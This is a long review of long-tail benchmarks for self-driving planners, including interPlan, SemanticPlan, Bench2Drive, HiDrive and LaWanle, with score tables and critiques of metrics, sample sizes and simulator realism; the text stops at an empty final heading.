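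- Accident site: crashed vehicles stand in the way, in positions typical of a rear-end collision or a collision with crossing traffic.
- Jaywalkers: pedestrians start to cross when the ego vehicle approaches, at places such as bus stops.
- Nudge: the car has to edge round a parked vehicle.
- Overtake: the car has to pass a parked vehicle by using the oncoming lane.
- Lane change: the goal is in a different lane. This accounts for three of the eight types, with light, medium and heavy traffic.

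The jaywalkers respond to the approaching car instead of replaying a recording, so the planner should always have a chance to react. For the lane changes, the developers filled the road with extra cars, at most 33 m apart in heavy traffic and 100 m apart in light traffic. Some brake as soon as the ego vehicle enters their lane, while others react only once it is fully in the lane.

The developers also changed nuPlan's closed-loop score in three ways:

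1. The share of required lane changes that the car completes becomes part of the weighted average.
2. A car that gets stuck behind an obstacle scores zero for the scenario.
3. In the overtaking and accident scenarios, the car loses nothing for driving against the traffic direction, because it has to use the oncoming lane.

### Safe failures and their scores

The developers tested eight existing planners in 2024, none trained on the edited scenarios. PDM-Closed scored highest, with 42 out of 100, compared with 92 on Val14, the ordinary nuPlan test set. At accident sites, every planner scored zero except DTPP, which generates several paths and chooses between them with a learned cost function. DTPP scored 18, about what a planner would get by succeeding in two scenarios out of ten.

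The table shows four of these planners and three others. The lane-change column is the average for the three traffic densities.

| Planner | Construction | Accident | Jaywalkers | Nudge | Overtake | Lane change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 31 |
| IDM with lane changes | 21 | 0 | 66 | 0 | 0 | 54 | 31 |
| DTPP | 18 | 18 | 44 | 10 | 0 | 37 | 25 |
| PDM-Closed | 18 | 0 | 48 | 74 | 9 | 62 | 42 |
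| Language-model hybrid | 27 | 20 | 48 | 93 | 28 | 70 | 53 |
| Diffusion-ES | 71 | 51 | 13 | 88 | 52 | 60 | 57 |
| SAH-Drive | 72 | 44 | 47 | 80 | 78 | 63 | 64 |

A planner can score zero at an accident site without hitting anything. In the paper's illustrated case, PDM-Closed stops in front of the wreck and stays there. It can move only a metre to either side, so stopping is the best it can do, but it gets the same score as a planner that drives into the wreck at full speed. On a real road, a robotaxi stuck behind a crash is a nuisance, and its operator can send help.

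PDM-Closed has a perfect 100 in the results' no-collision column, but that column covers only the 30 lane-change scenarios. The evidence that it stopped safely at the accident sites is the illustrated case and the planner's design, which makes it brake when every path would lead to a collision.

Failing safely earns much more in the lane-change scenarios. PDM-Closed never reached the goal lane and still scored 62. The version of IDM that can change lanes reached it 52% of the time, but its no-collision score was 80, and it averaged 54. Ranking PDM-Closed higher seems right for safety, since IDM sometimes crashed, but it is hard to reconcile with a zero for waiting behind a wreck. If staying in the wrong lane also scored zero, PDM-Closed's overall score would drop from 42 to 19. If instead it stopped safely at all ten accident sites and each stop earned 62, its overall score would rise to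 50.

The jaywalker results are more worrying than the zeros at accident sites. PDM-Closed scored 48, while plain IDM scored 66. In two scenarios PDM-Closed reacted too late to avoid the pedestrian, and in a third it swerved past pedestrians at high speed instead of waiting for them. The paper attributes this to a two-second look-ahead, presumably meaning the limit for PDM-Closed's emergency braking, since it simulates its candidate paths for four seconds.

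interPlan's developers built the language-model hybrid. Once a second, a language model picks a manoeuvre from a list, such as merging left or overtaking the obstacle, and PDM-Closed carries it out. The version in the table uses a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. With a larger Llama model, the hybrid scored 48 overall but only 10 at accident sites. With GPT-3.5, it scored 40 overall and 0 at accident sites. The hybrid often switched back and forth between overtaking and waiting until it got stuck. These language models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

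### Later scores on interPlan

Later planners have done much better. SAH-Drive runs PDM-Closed alongside a diffusion model that proposes more varied paths, and switches between them according to how their plans score. It improves on PDM-Closed most in overtaking, where the score rose from 9 to 78. *SAH-Drive* also tested the two halves separately. The learned half scored 62 and the rule-based half 40, so most of the improvement comes from better candidate paths.

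Bolder planning also has drawbacks. Diffusion-ES, which searches through paths from a similar model, passes about half of the accident sites but scores only 13 with jaywalkers, because it hits pedestrians who appear suddenly. It also takes about five seconds to produce a plan, far too long for a real car. SAH-Drive avoids most of the loss with jaywalkers, but its lane-change score of 63 is almost the same as that of PDM-Closed, which never reached the goal lane, so it probably still completes few of these lane changes.

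*RAD-LAD* reports a score of 72 for RAD, the rule-based planner that adds lane changes and repeated route searches to PDM-Closed. RAD recovers about half of the points that PDM-Closed loses, without any learned model. On a separate set of interPlan scenarios, favouring plans that end closer to the goal raised RAD's score from 84 to 90, and relaxing the traffic rules at a blockage raised it to 93. These results support the paper's view that much of the difficulty lies in manoeuvring. They support it more strongly than the results on Test14-hard, where RAD led PDM-Closed by only about five points.

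LAD, a planner built on a small language model, scores 40 alone and 74 when combined with RAD. The paper argues that language helps most in complex interactions, but the combination's two-point gain over RAD alone amounts to fewer than two extra passes across 80 scenarios. The overall score is also a poor measure of performance at crash sites, since a planner could fail all ten of them and still score 87.5.

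### Road users controlled by language models

interPlan's added pedestrians and cars follow simple rules. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, put language models in control of them instead. Each simulated person has a written role, such as someone chasing a hat that the wind has blown into the road. Every two seconds, the model receives a description and a picture of the surroundings, along with the result of its last action. It then chooses a direction and a speed, and sometimes an action such as picking up a parcel or getting into a car. A smaller network, trained on about 1.4 million pedestrian movements from nuPlan, turns these choices into a natural-looking path.

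For vehicles, the language model chooses only manoeuvres, such as parking or changing lanes, and ordinary software carries them out. The vehicles' no-collision score was 0.91 this way and 0.29 when the model plotted their paths itself.

The resulting benchmark, SemanticPlan, has more than 230 scenarios of over 50 types, all set in nuPlan scenes. They include a wedding convoy, a dog that chases a squirrel into the lane, and people drying crops on half the road. Gu and colleagues split them into a collision-prone track and a semantic track.

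On the collision-prone track, a scenario's score is the car's progress multiplied by a safety score. The safety score is reduced if the car leaves the road and is zero after an at-fault collision. The table shows six of the eight planners, with scores scaled to 100.

| Planner | Progress | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | 85.6 | 77.4 | 65.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 85.5 | 76.7 | 64.4 |
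| PLUTO | 92.4 | 66.4 | 61.6 |
| IDM | 81.8 | 50.7 | 40.9 |
| PlanTF | 86.1 | 45.9 | 38.0 |
| Diffusion Planner | 93.5 | 42.5 | 37.3 |

Diffusion Planner makes the most progress of the six and has the worst safety score. PDM-Closed does well, probably because these cases mostly require slowing down in time, whereas interPlan's obstacles force the car to leave its lane. A planner can therefore do well on one long-tail benchmark and poorly on another, even though both use the same simulator.

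To save computing time in the collision-prone track, Gu and colleagues generated the pedestrians' movements in advance, in three versions per scenario, and replayed them for every planner. The person chasing the hat therefore does not react to the car under test, so the track lacks the main advantage of using language models. It takes 1.5 hours to run on eight graphics processors, compared with 15.1 hours for the semantic track, where the models respond live.

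The semantic track tests judgement as well as safety. For example, the car should obey a police officer's signals and keep its distance from an ambulance crew at work. It may have to honk at a cat asleep on the road, but not at an injured cyclist. Gu and colleagues report that adding a language model to IDM for such decisions raised its score from 35 to 39. A version that could also order the car to stop cut the penalty for breaking the scenario's special rules from 56 to 15, but it made so little progress that its overall score fell to 31.

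The simulated people do not always do what the designers intended. In the ten types of scenario where software could check whether the planned event took place, the event occurred in 89% of runs. With a smaller language model, the rate was 65%.

### Scenarios written by language models

Editing scenes by hand takes experts a lot of time, so *AGENTS-LLM* (Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to do it. The model receives a text description of the lanes and road users, along with a plain-English instruction, such as a request to add a parked vehicle about 21.4 m ahead and slightly off the lane's centre. It returns the position, size and heading of each new object. Yao and colleagues recreated the 50 interPlan scenarios without a lane-change goal this way.

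GPT-4o made 5 errors in the 50 scenarios, Gemini 1.5 Flash made 15 and Llama 3.1 70B made 16. Some vehicles were at the wrong distance or off the road, and in one scene two crashed cars overlapped far too much. Small errors can defeat the purpose of a scenario. For example, a van meant to block the view before a junction won't do so if it is placed a few metres further on, behind the junction. Having a second model check the first one's work made the scenes from the two weaker models more convincing. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

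Nine driving researchers then compared pairs of scenes without knowing who or what had made them. After 5,760 comparisons, the hand-made scenes had a rating of 1042 and GPT-4o's had 1039, so the researchers would prefer a hand-made scene to one of GPT-4o's about 50.4% of the time. They judged still overhead images, so the result covers where objects are placed but not how they behave. The instructions also gave the model fairly exact distances, so the people who wrote them had already decided what would make each scene difficult.

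A version of PDM-Closed that could move up to four metres sideways scored 51.9 on the hand-made scenes and 49.6 on GPT-4o's, so the two sets were about equally hard for it. (The wider movement means these scores can't be compared with its 42 on interPlan.) Yao and colleagues take the similar scores as evidence that their method works. But similar average scores are poor evidence that the scenes are sound, because PDM-Closed also scored 53.5 and 54.0 on the two weaker models' scenes, which contained about three times as many errors.

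### Short scripted routes in CARLA

End-to-end planners need camera images, so most constructed tests for them use a simulator that renders the whole scene. In 2024, the official test routes for one such simulator, CARLA, were 7 to 10 km long and full of hazards, and planners scored below 10 out of 100. Each red light a car ran also multiplied its score by 0.7, so a car that completed 90% of a route scored 90 without a fault, 63 after running one red light and 44 after running two.

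*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) has 220 routes, each about 150 m long. They cover 44 situations, such as a car cutting in or a construction site, with five routes for each situation in different towns and weather. Because the routes are short, an early mistake doesn't hide how a planner handles later situations. The results show which situations the planner cannot handle, but not whether it can drive for an hour without a mistake.

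The best planner that Jia and colleagues tested in 2024 had a driving score of 42.9 and completed 31% of the routes in time and without a violation. *SteerVLA* reports 90.7 and 74% for a planner in which one vision-language model describes what the car should do and another turns the description into a path. This planner still commits a violation or runs out of time on about a quarter of these very short routes, so the benchmark is further from solved than it looks from the driving score.

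SteerVLA also takes 2.5 seconds to make a decision on the hardware used for the test. In the simulator it makes 20 decisions per second of driving, because the simulation pauses until each decision is ready. A real car at 10 m/s would travel 25 m before the first decision arrived. Its developers say they did not try to make the planner faster for this work. Until someone does, its scores for hard braking and jaywalkers apply only to a simulated car that reacts far faster than a real one running SteerVLA could.

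### The long-tail subset of Bench2Drive

SteerVLA's developers regard 11 categories as long-tail, with five or ten routes each and 80 in all. They compared their planner with SimLingo, the strongest earlier planner in their comparison.

| Category | Routes | SimLingo | SteerVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction zone | 10 | 62.7 | 96.5 |
| Traffic accident | 10 | 68.9 | 86.3 |
| Blocked intersection | 5 | 76.9 | 100 |
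| Emergency vehicle | 5 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Illegally parked vehicle | 10 | 96.0 | 100 |
| Crossing vehicle runs a red light | 5 | 71.9 | 72.1 |
| Opening car door | 5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Roadside cyclist | 10 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Hard braking | 5 | 100 | 98.9 |
| Jaywalking pedestrian | 10 | 100 | 95.0 |
| All routes | 80 | 83.9 | 91.9 |

SteerVLA leads by 8 points on the subset, compared with about 3 on the other 140 routes. About 80% of its lead on the subset comes from the 20 construction and accident routes. The paper credits the planner's detailed reasoning about other vehicles. That may be right, but the gain is limited to getting past obstacles, with no improvement on cyclists, car doors or vehicles that run red lights.

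SteerVLA does clearly worse in only one category, jaywalking. Hitting a pedestrian halves CARLA's driving score for the route, so a score of 95 is what a planner would get if it hit a pedestrian on one of the ten routes and drove the other nine perfectly. Other combinations of faults could also produce this average, so a score in the nineties doesn't show whether the planner avoided the most serious kind of failure.

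### HiDrive and the drop in scores

With scores on Bench2Drive close to 90, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *HiDrive*, made a harder set of 330 short routes. It covers 94 situations, which they group into 30 abilities. Some are ordinary, such as turning at traffic lights. Others involve brake failure, a car coming the wrong way, or broken traffic lights. The score also covers manners:

driving score = route completion × legal score × ethics score

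The legal and ethics scores start at 1 and shrink with each fault. Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the legal score by 0.5, or by 0.6 if the car braked just before the impact. Speeding through a puddle beside pedestrians multiplies the ethics score by 0.8. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian without braking and splashes another therefore scores 1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 out of 100.

KnowVal, the best of ten planners, scored 46.6. SimLingo scored 42.3, about half its score of 85.9 on Bench2Drive. Xia and colleagues attribute such low scores to rare objects, complex interactions, and legal and ethical demands. Ethical demands explain little of SimLingo's drop, because its ethics score is 95. It loses most of its points for unfinished routes, collisions, and other legal faults.

 

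Nine of the ten planners score lowest on the basic abilities. SimLingo, for example, scores 39 on these, 50 on the abilities that involve rules and manners, and 44 on dilemmas. Xia and colleagues explain that the basic routes test car handling, where a crash or a jam ends the drive, whereas a car that splashes someone can still finish. The graphics may also affect the scores, because all ten planners learned from Bench2Drive's data and HiDrive uses a newer version of CARLA with different lighting and textures. Running the old Bench2Drive routes with the new graphics would show how much of the drop comes from the change in appearance.

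### Edited photographs and rebuilt work zones

ExceptionDrive, by Luo and colleagues, is one of two other methods that start from real images. It uses matched pairs of camera images, with a hazard edited into one image of each pair. Because the rest of the scene is the same, a planner that makes the same plan for both images has ignored the hazard. None of the seven planners they tested responded as the hazard required in more than 21.03% of cases.

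The pairs show that the difficulty of the underlying scene doesn't explain this very low figure, but flaws in the editing still could. A planner may overlook an artificial hole in the road because its shadows or edges look slightly wrong, although a real hole could also look unlike anything in the training data.

ROADWork4D consists of work zones rebuilt from dashcam video. Road crews chose where the cones and barrels went, so the layouts include oddities that a designer might never think of. But a dashcam records only what is in front of the car, so the reconstruction software has to estimate the rest. A planner that takes a different path from the original driver will depend more on those estimates.

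### Are the scenes realistic enough?

interPlan's developers reply to doubts about realism by pointing to the alternatives. Recordings contain too few of these events, staging them is expensive and often morally questionable, and scenes made from scratch are less realistic than edited ones. They also say that they wanted varied and reasonable traffic, not a faithful copy of real traffic. Yao and colleagues add that a planner may fail in a wholly artificial scene just because it looks unlike the training data, and that small edits to a real scene reduce this risk.

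Editing a recording can leave the scene inconsistent. After a real crash, drivers slow down, merge early and steer round the wreck, which gives an approaching car plenty of clues. But in interPlan, an object-level planner has to recognise the crash mainly from overlapping stationary boxes.

Nobody has driven the edited scenes either, so there is no human path to show what score is possible, as there is on Test14-hard, where the recorded human path scores about 86 out of 100. For interPlan, the best available check is whether some planner succeeds. The language-model hybrid scored 93 on nudging, so most of those scenarios must be solvable. At accident sites, the highest score *SAH-Drive* reports is 53, from a variant of its planner, and the rest of those scenarios could be either hard or impossible.

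How much realism matters depends on why a planner fails. PDM-Closed cannot pass a wreck because it cannot move far enough sideways, and better graphics or more realistic traffic would not change that. If a camera-based planner fails on HiDrive, the cause may be poor decision-making or just unfamiliar textures. In either case, success is harder to generalize to real roads, because real crash sites have complications that the designers left out.

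### Who chooses the cases?

Designers mostly choose situations from experience. For SemanticPlan, annotators listed about 80 situations they considered long-tail, then dropped those the simulator could not show well, such as snow, potholes and small debris. Some situations, such as crops drying on the road, are familiar in some countries and almost unknown in others. Traffic rules also differ between countries. HiDrive waives the penalty for crossing a red light to make way for an emergency vehicle, but a British driver could be fined for doing so.

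The choice can also favour the designers' own planner. interPlan's developers introduced the hybrid planner that first led the benchmark, and SteerVLA's developers picked the subset on which it leads. Some of HiDrive's developers also worked on KnowVal, which ranks first on HiDrive. This can happen without bad faith, because people who believe an ability matters will naturally build both a planner that has it and a test that rewards it.

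Publishing the benchmark partly addresses this problem, because other teams can then test their own planners on it. On interPlan, unrelated planners have since overtaken the original hybrid by a wide margin. The results on SemanticPlan's collision-prone track are also reassuring, since older planners from another team came first and second.

### Five or ten routes per category

With ten scenarios per category, one pass or failure can change the score by ten points. At accident sites, SAH-Drive scores 44 and Diffusion-ES 51, and this seven-point gap is smaller than the change one scenario can make. Bench2Drive's "give way" skill covers two situations, with ten routes in total, so SteerVLA's lead of 60% to 50% over SimLingo amounts to one route.

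Suppose two equally good planners each have a 50% chance of passing any scenario, and every result is independent. Their scores will differ by 20 points or more about half the time on ten scenarios, and by 40 points or more about a third of the time on five. Real comparisons are usually less random because some scenarios are easy or hard for both planners, but a ranking within one category still means little unless the gap is very large.

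Ten scenarios can be enough to show that a planner lacks an ability. When PDM-Closed fails at all ten accident sites and its design explains why, testing it at another hundred would add little. The extra sites would be much more useful for a planner that passes five of the ten, because its developers need to know which kinds of accident site it can handle.

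## Experiments on turns, U-turns and collision avoidance

A benchmark score that combines many situations can hide poor performance on a basic manoeuvre. The planners WA-JEPA and garage both score 0.46 out of 1 on HUGSIM, a simulator that rebuilds recorded scenes and renders the car's camera views wherever it drives. Yet WA-JEPA passes 68% of HUGSIM's turns and garage only 51%, according to *LaWanle*. Some researchers therefore test one manoeuvre at a time. They have tested ordinary turns and imminent collisions fairly thoroughly, but U-turns hardly at all.

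### Simple turns

LaWanle's 269 turns are right-angle turns at crossroads and T-junctions. Of these, 99 come from HUGSIM and the rest from two similar simulators, 57 from AlpaSim and 113 from Odyssey. The pass rule is lenient, as a planner can still pass if it runs a red light or crosses a lane marking. A turn that another car ruins counts as neither a pass nor a failure.

The team tested six released end-to-end planners and one of its own, a lane-keeping model it had trained further. The table shows the percentage of turns each planner passed. "Home" marks the simulator on which a planner's developers trained it or reported results.

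| Planner | NAVSIM score (PDMS) | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 19 | 13 | 42 |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 13 | 38 | 54 (home) |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9 | 33 | 68 (home) |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66 (home) | 28 | 42 |
| garage | 88.6 | 54 (home) | 41 | 51 |
| Retrained lane-keeper | 88.5 | 76 (home) | 56 | 47 |
| Human driver's recorded path | 94.6 | 100 | 89 | 88 |

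The six released planners pass 36% on average. The human figures come from replaying the recordings, and most of the points the replays lose have little to do with turning. On HUGSIM, the replay fails only when it collides with cars that the simulator added to the scene. On Odyssey, a corner of the car extends past the edge of the mapped road by at most 0.78 m.

NAVSIM results show almost no sign of this problem. The team selected 2,406 moments in navtest at which the human driver turns by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. The four released planners with a NAVSIM score succeed on 86% to 95% of them, under a stricter rule that does count red lights. But in about half of these moments the car is already turning, so the planner only has to continue the turn. Even at the start of a turn, a plan that goes straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds. In one example, a plan that goes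 straight scores 0.95 and one that turns scores 0.98.

In nine out of ten failed turns, the car hits no other vehicle. The most common failure is leaving the road, which the audit of Val14 had dismissed as a basic error. The four best planners on Odyssey pass 33% to 56% of its turns but 87% to 91% of equally long stretches of straight road.

The planners fail in different ways. The navigation command has almost no effect on WA-JEPA's plan. Changing the command from left to right at a T-junction moves the end of the plan by less than one degree. The model could learn to plan without the command because it was rarely needed in training. In 78% of NAVSIM's training turns, the car's recent motion already reveals the turn.

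DrivoR follows the turn command mainly at low speed, but it reaches the junctions it misses at about 8.6 m/s. The team reran 110 turns that DrivoR had missed, with its speed input set to only 2 m/s. It then turned in 63 of them and passed 33. Alpamayo 1.5 most often stalls on HUGSIM. Within 25 m of a turn, its written reasoning mentions turning at most 17% of the time and is mostly about the car ahead, the traffic lights or stopping.

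### The home advantage

The five planners that were each developed on one of the three simulators pass 64% of the turns on their own simulator and 36% on the other two. The gap is widest on AlpaSim, where the three planners developed on it pass 54% to 76% of the turns and the other four pass at most 19%. None of the planners was developed on Odyssey, and no released planner passes more than 41% of the turns there.

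Memorised scenes probably don't explain these results. Alpamayo 1.5 was trained on clips from the dataset behind AlpaSim, but at least 46 of the 57 turns come from clips held out of its training, and the team could not check the other 11. WA-JEPA and DrivoR were not trained on HUGSIM's scenes, though their developers may have kept the versions that did best on HUGSIM. The cameras also matter because AlpaSim and Odyssey render fixed sets of them. The team therefore had to synthesise the views that some planners need, and up to 62% of one of UniAD's rear views on Odyssey was black.

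The advantage is less clear on HUGSIM, where UniAD does slightly better than DrivoR even though it wasn't developed on that simulator. HUGSIM also has turns at only 22 places, and only 4 of the 21 differences between pairs of planners are statistically clear. A claim that a planner can turn is therefore much stronger if it holds on a simulator that the planner's developers didn't use.

### A few degrees at the junction

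Planners often passed a HUGSIM turn from some of its eight starts and failed it from others. Most did so on 23% to 41% of the turns, and AutoVLA did so on 69%. Successful and failed drives approached the junction in much the same way and diverged inside it. Ten metres before the junction, four out of five drives were heading within two degrees of the successful ones, but two in five of these still failed.

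To find out why, the team reran turns that a planner had passed and disturbed the car as it entered the junction. The table shows how many then failed.

| Disturbance | garage | Retrained lane-keeper | WA-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved 5 cm sideways | 0 of 34 | 1 of 54 | 0 of 88 |
| Rotated 2° towards the inside of the turn | 1 of 17 | 1 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the inside | 3 of 17 | 5 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
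| Rotated 6° towards the inside | 4 of 17 | 6 of 27 | 0 of 44 |
| Rotated 4° towards the outside | 0 of 17 | 0 of 26 | 14 of 44 |

A four-degree rotation in the wrong direction makes a planner fail between a fifth and a third of the turns it can otherwise make. The wrong direction depends on the planner and on the simulator's controller, which converts plans into steering.

The 5 cm sideways shift is a weak comparison because it is a far smaller disturbance than a four-degree heading error, which puts a car 70 cm off its line after 10 m. The comparison shows that interfering with the car doesn't in itself cause failures, but it doesn't show that heading matters more than position.

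A second experiment gives better evidence on that point. The team reran 71 failed turns, rotating each new plan by the car's current heading error, typically one or two degrees. This rescued 36 of them. Rotating the plans by the same angle in a random direction rescued only 3, and correcting the car's position as well as its heading rescued no more than correcting heading alone. In 42 of the 71 turns, the car had run wide on Odyssey, so the success rate may not apply to other kinds of failure. No real car could use this correction, because it requires knowing the path the human driver took.

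These results fit the usual explanation for why planners do worse in closed-loop tests. At positions on the human driver's path, garage planned the turn badly in only 2% to 3% of frames inside a junction. When it drove by itself, this rose to 12%. The computer-rendered images don't seem to be the cause, because garage made about as few bad plans from them as from real photographs.

### Training a planner to turn

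If planners fail because they reach positions that human drivers never did, practice in those positions should help. The team tested this on the lane-keeping model from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The model was not designed to turn at junctions. They retrained 5% of its parameters in two stages. In the first, it learned from recordings of human driving. In the second, it drove in AlpaSim, and a program with access to the map labelled each position it reached with a path back to the lane.

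| Turns passed | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original lane-keeper | 19% | 11% | 3% |
| After both stages | 76% | 56% | 47% |

On AlpaSim, the first stage alone raised the pass rate to 51%. Leaving out the labelled positions from the model's own driving lowered the final rates by 9 to 15 points, so they account for a limited part of the gain. The improvement on Odyssey and HUGSIM is more impressive than the one on AlpaSim because the model did no practice driving on either. But 68 of Odyssey's 100 scenes come from drives that also appear in its training data. The team found no sign that this helped, though their check could only have detected a large effect.

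Much of the retrained model's lead on Odyssey also comes from reaching more junctions, since the released planners often left the route earlier. On the 46 turns that every planner reached, the retrained model passed 47% and came fifth, behind garage with 57%.

The team next pushed the car off its line during training and taught it to return, but this was less successful. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes in the simulator, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without them. But it passed no more ordinary turns on any of the three simulators, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 points lower. It had learned to rely on the navigation system's route line, which on Odyssey runs metres outside the lane at some corners. Of 12 Odyssey turns that the model could make before this extra training, it now made 2 with the original route line and 11 with an accurate one.

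A planner trained with random shifts to the route line gained 8 to 9 points on Odyssey, but a comparison version trained for just as long without any new data showed most of the same gain. Few papers on driving planners include such a comparison, and some of the improvements they report could also come from longer training.

### U-turns

LaWanle leaves out U-turns, and AlpaSim has only two in 433 scenes. The best-documented test, which is much older and even smaller, is in *Tokenize the World into Object-level Knowledge to Address Long-tail Events* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024). They searched nuScenes by hand for rare manoeuvres and found one three-point turn in the evaluation data and none in the training data. They used 25 frames from that turn, or about 12 seconds of driving.

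One experiment compared PARA-Drive, a conventional end-to-end planner, with TOKEN, which passes PARA-Drive's information about each object in the scene to a language model. Both received the command to make a three-point turn and planned the next three seconds from each frame. The test was open-loop, so neither planner had to complete the turn.

| Average over three seconds | PARA-Drive | TOKEN | Agent-Driver |
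|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human path | 1.29 m | 1.18 m | 1.26 m |
| Collision rate | 5.3% | 4.0% | 8.7% |
| Heading error at 3 seconds | 1.03 rad (59°) | 0.71 rad (41°) | 1.23 rad (70°) |

Agent-Driver is an earlier planner based on GPT-3.5. TOKEN has the smallest heading error, but at 41 degrees it is still large. Tian and colleagues report that TOKEN improves on PARA-Drive by 60%. That seems too high, because the average they give for PARA-Drive doesn't match its errors at one, two and three seconds. Those errors imply an improvement of about 44%.

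The collision rates are based on very few events. Each plan has six points, so the 25 frames contain 150 points. PARA-Drive's rate matches collisions at eight of these points, and TOKEN's matches collisions at six.

More importantly, neither planner produced the reversing step that a three-point turn requires. As the human driver approached the kerb to stop and reverse, both still planned to drive forwards. TOKEN had correctly identified the need to turn sharply left, which is useful, but a car following its plan at that moment would have kept going towards the kerb.

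Tian and colleagues then added 40 synthetic three-point turns to the training data. They report that the average distance from the human path fell to 0.73 m and that the collisions disappeared. This suggests that a few examples can help a lot. However, the paper gives identical distance errors, at every time step, for another version of TOKEN that was trained without these examples and received the car's speed and acceleration instead. One set was probably copied by mistake, and it isn't clear which.

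Even with perfect figures, one scene could show only that a planner lacks an ability, not that it has one. The 25 frames share a street, a driver and a set of parked cars, so they are closer to one observation than to 25. A planner that does well on them might still fail on a narrower road or with a car approaching. There doesn't seem to be a larger public test of U-turns, or one devoted to turns in tight spaces, though LaWanle's turns come closest to that. On HUGSIM, five of the seven planners failed mostly by cutting the corner, driving more than half a metre inside the human driver's path.

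### Pedestrians at a turn

Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, used interPlan's editing tools to build InterPlan-LongTail, a test for object-level planners. They edited each of ten nuPlan scenes in eight ways to make 80 fixed scenarios. Every scenario has at least one added pedestrian who steps into the road, and the car has to turn in three of the eight versions.

The test was built to evaluate AWM-Planner, a version of the learned planner Plan-R1 trained further against adversarial simulated drivers. Scores are out of 100.

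| Situation | Plan-R1 | AWM-Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn, dense traffic | 52.6 | 51.9 |
| Right turn, dense traffic | 43.5 | 50.3 |
| Left turn, medium traffic | 31.2 | 38.0 |
| Straight on, dense traffic, assertive drivers | 33.3 | 42.0 |
| Straight on, dense traffic, cautious drivers | 33.3 | 42.1 |
| Straight on, dense traffic, mixed drivers | 33.3 | 41.2 |
| Straight on, medium traffic | 26.8 | 34.1 |
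| Two pedestrians, one after the other | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| All | 34.9 | 40.7 |

Both planners score higher on average in the three turning situations than when they go straight, perhaps because a car that is about to turn has already slowed down. Lower speed may also explain why Plan-R1 scores 21 points higher on left turns in dense traffic than in medium traffic. But with only ten scenarios per row, two or three different outcomes could produce a gap of that size.

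Plan-R1 scores 33.3 whether the surrounding drivers are assertive, cautious or mixed. The outcome seems to depend on the pedestrian and hardly at all on the other drivers, so these 30 scenarios may be little more than ten scenarios repeated three times.

The rule-based PDM-Closed scores highest, at 45.9. This would fit its good results on Gu and colleagues' collision-prone track, where it also mainly had to slow down in time. But PDM-Hybrid, whose learned part shouldn't affect how the car drives, scores only 27.8. The two are never more than a point apart on the ordinary nuPlan tests in the same paper, so an 18-point gap suggests that something went wrong in one of the runs. AWM-Planner's six-point lead over Plan-R1 also deserves some caution until someone explains this gap.

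Nie and colleagues also give only one score for each situation, which doesn't distinguish a planner that hits the pedestrian from one that waits and never completes the turn. In a test of yielding, these are the two failures it is most important to tell apart.

### Braking for something in the road

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *ReactBench-AD*, tested an even more basic ability: reacting to an object in the car's path. They took real camera images and inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car where the human driver would be 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The only changes to the images were the object and its shadow, so any change in a planner's path must be a response to it. The objects were easy to see, since an ordinary object detector found them in 99.3% of the edited front-camera images.

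The next table shows how much seeing the object helped when it was two seconds away. Each figure is the percentage-point increase in the share of safe plans over the same planner's plans for the original images.

| Planner | Scenes from | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Nvidia's dataset | 35.1 | 35.7 | 25.7 |
| Alpamayo 2 | Nvidia's dataset | 34.1 | 15.9 | 25.2 |
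| Alpamayo 1.5 | NAVSIM | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | NAVSIM | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | NAVSIM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | NAVSIM | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | NAVSIM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | NAVSIM | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

The last four planners barely react, slowing by less than 2 km/h before they hit something. Alpamayo 1.5 does best with a standing pedestrian in scenes from Nvidia's dataset, on which it was trained, but 62% of its plans there are still unsafe.

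Impossible situations don't explain these failures. With hard braking of 8 m/s², a car travelling at v m/s stops in v²/16 metres. An object t seconds away is vt metres ahead, so the car can stop in time if v is below 16t, ignoring reaction delay and the object's size. The limit is 8 m/s (29 km/h) when t = 0.5, and at least 58 km/h when t is one second or more. No car in the test was going faster than 40 km/h, so when Theodoridis and colleagues left out the cases where hard braking could not have avoided a collision, the results hardly changed.

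The pedestrian often appears in the Alpamayo models' written reasoning, but the models then fail to brake, so detecting the hazard is not their main difficulty. ReCogDrive's problem seems to be a lack of training examples. After brief training on edited scenes, it braked much more reliably, including for objects it hadn't trained on and in unedited scenes. The training changed only the part of the network that produces the path, and it worsened ordinary driving very little.

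The test puts the planners at a disadvantage by scoring a single plan, whereas a real car would make a new one a fraction of a second later and might brake then. For an object only half a second away, braking then would often be too late.

Luo and colleagues found similarly weak responses to edited images in ExceptionDrive. DrivoR came last of the seven planners, with a suitable response in only 4.9% of cases, although it scores within about a point of the human driver on NAVSIM. ST-P3, a much older planner, did best. Impromptu VLA changed its plans the most but was not the safest, so a planner can react strongly to a hazard and still do the wrong thing.

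### Staged collisions

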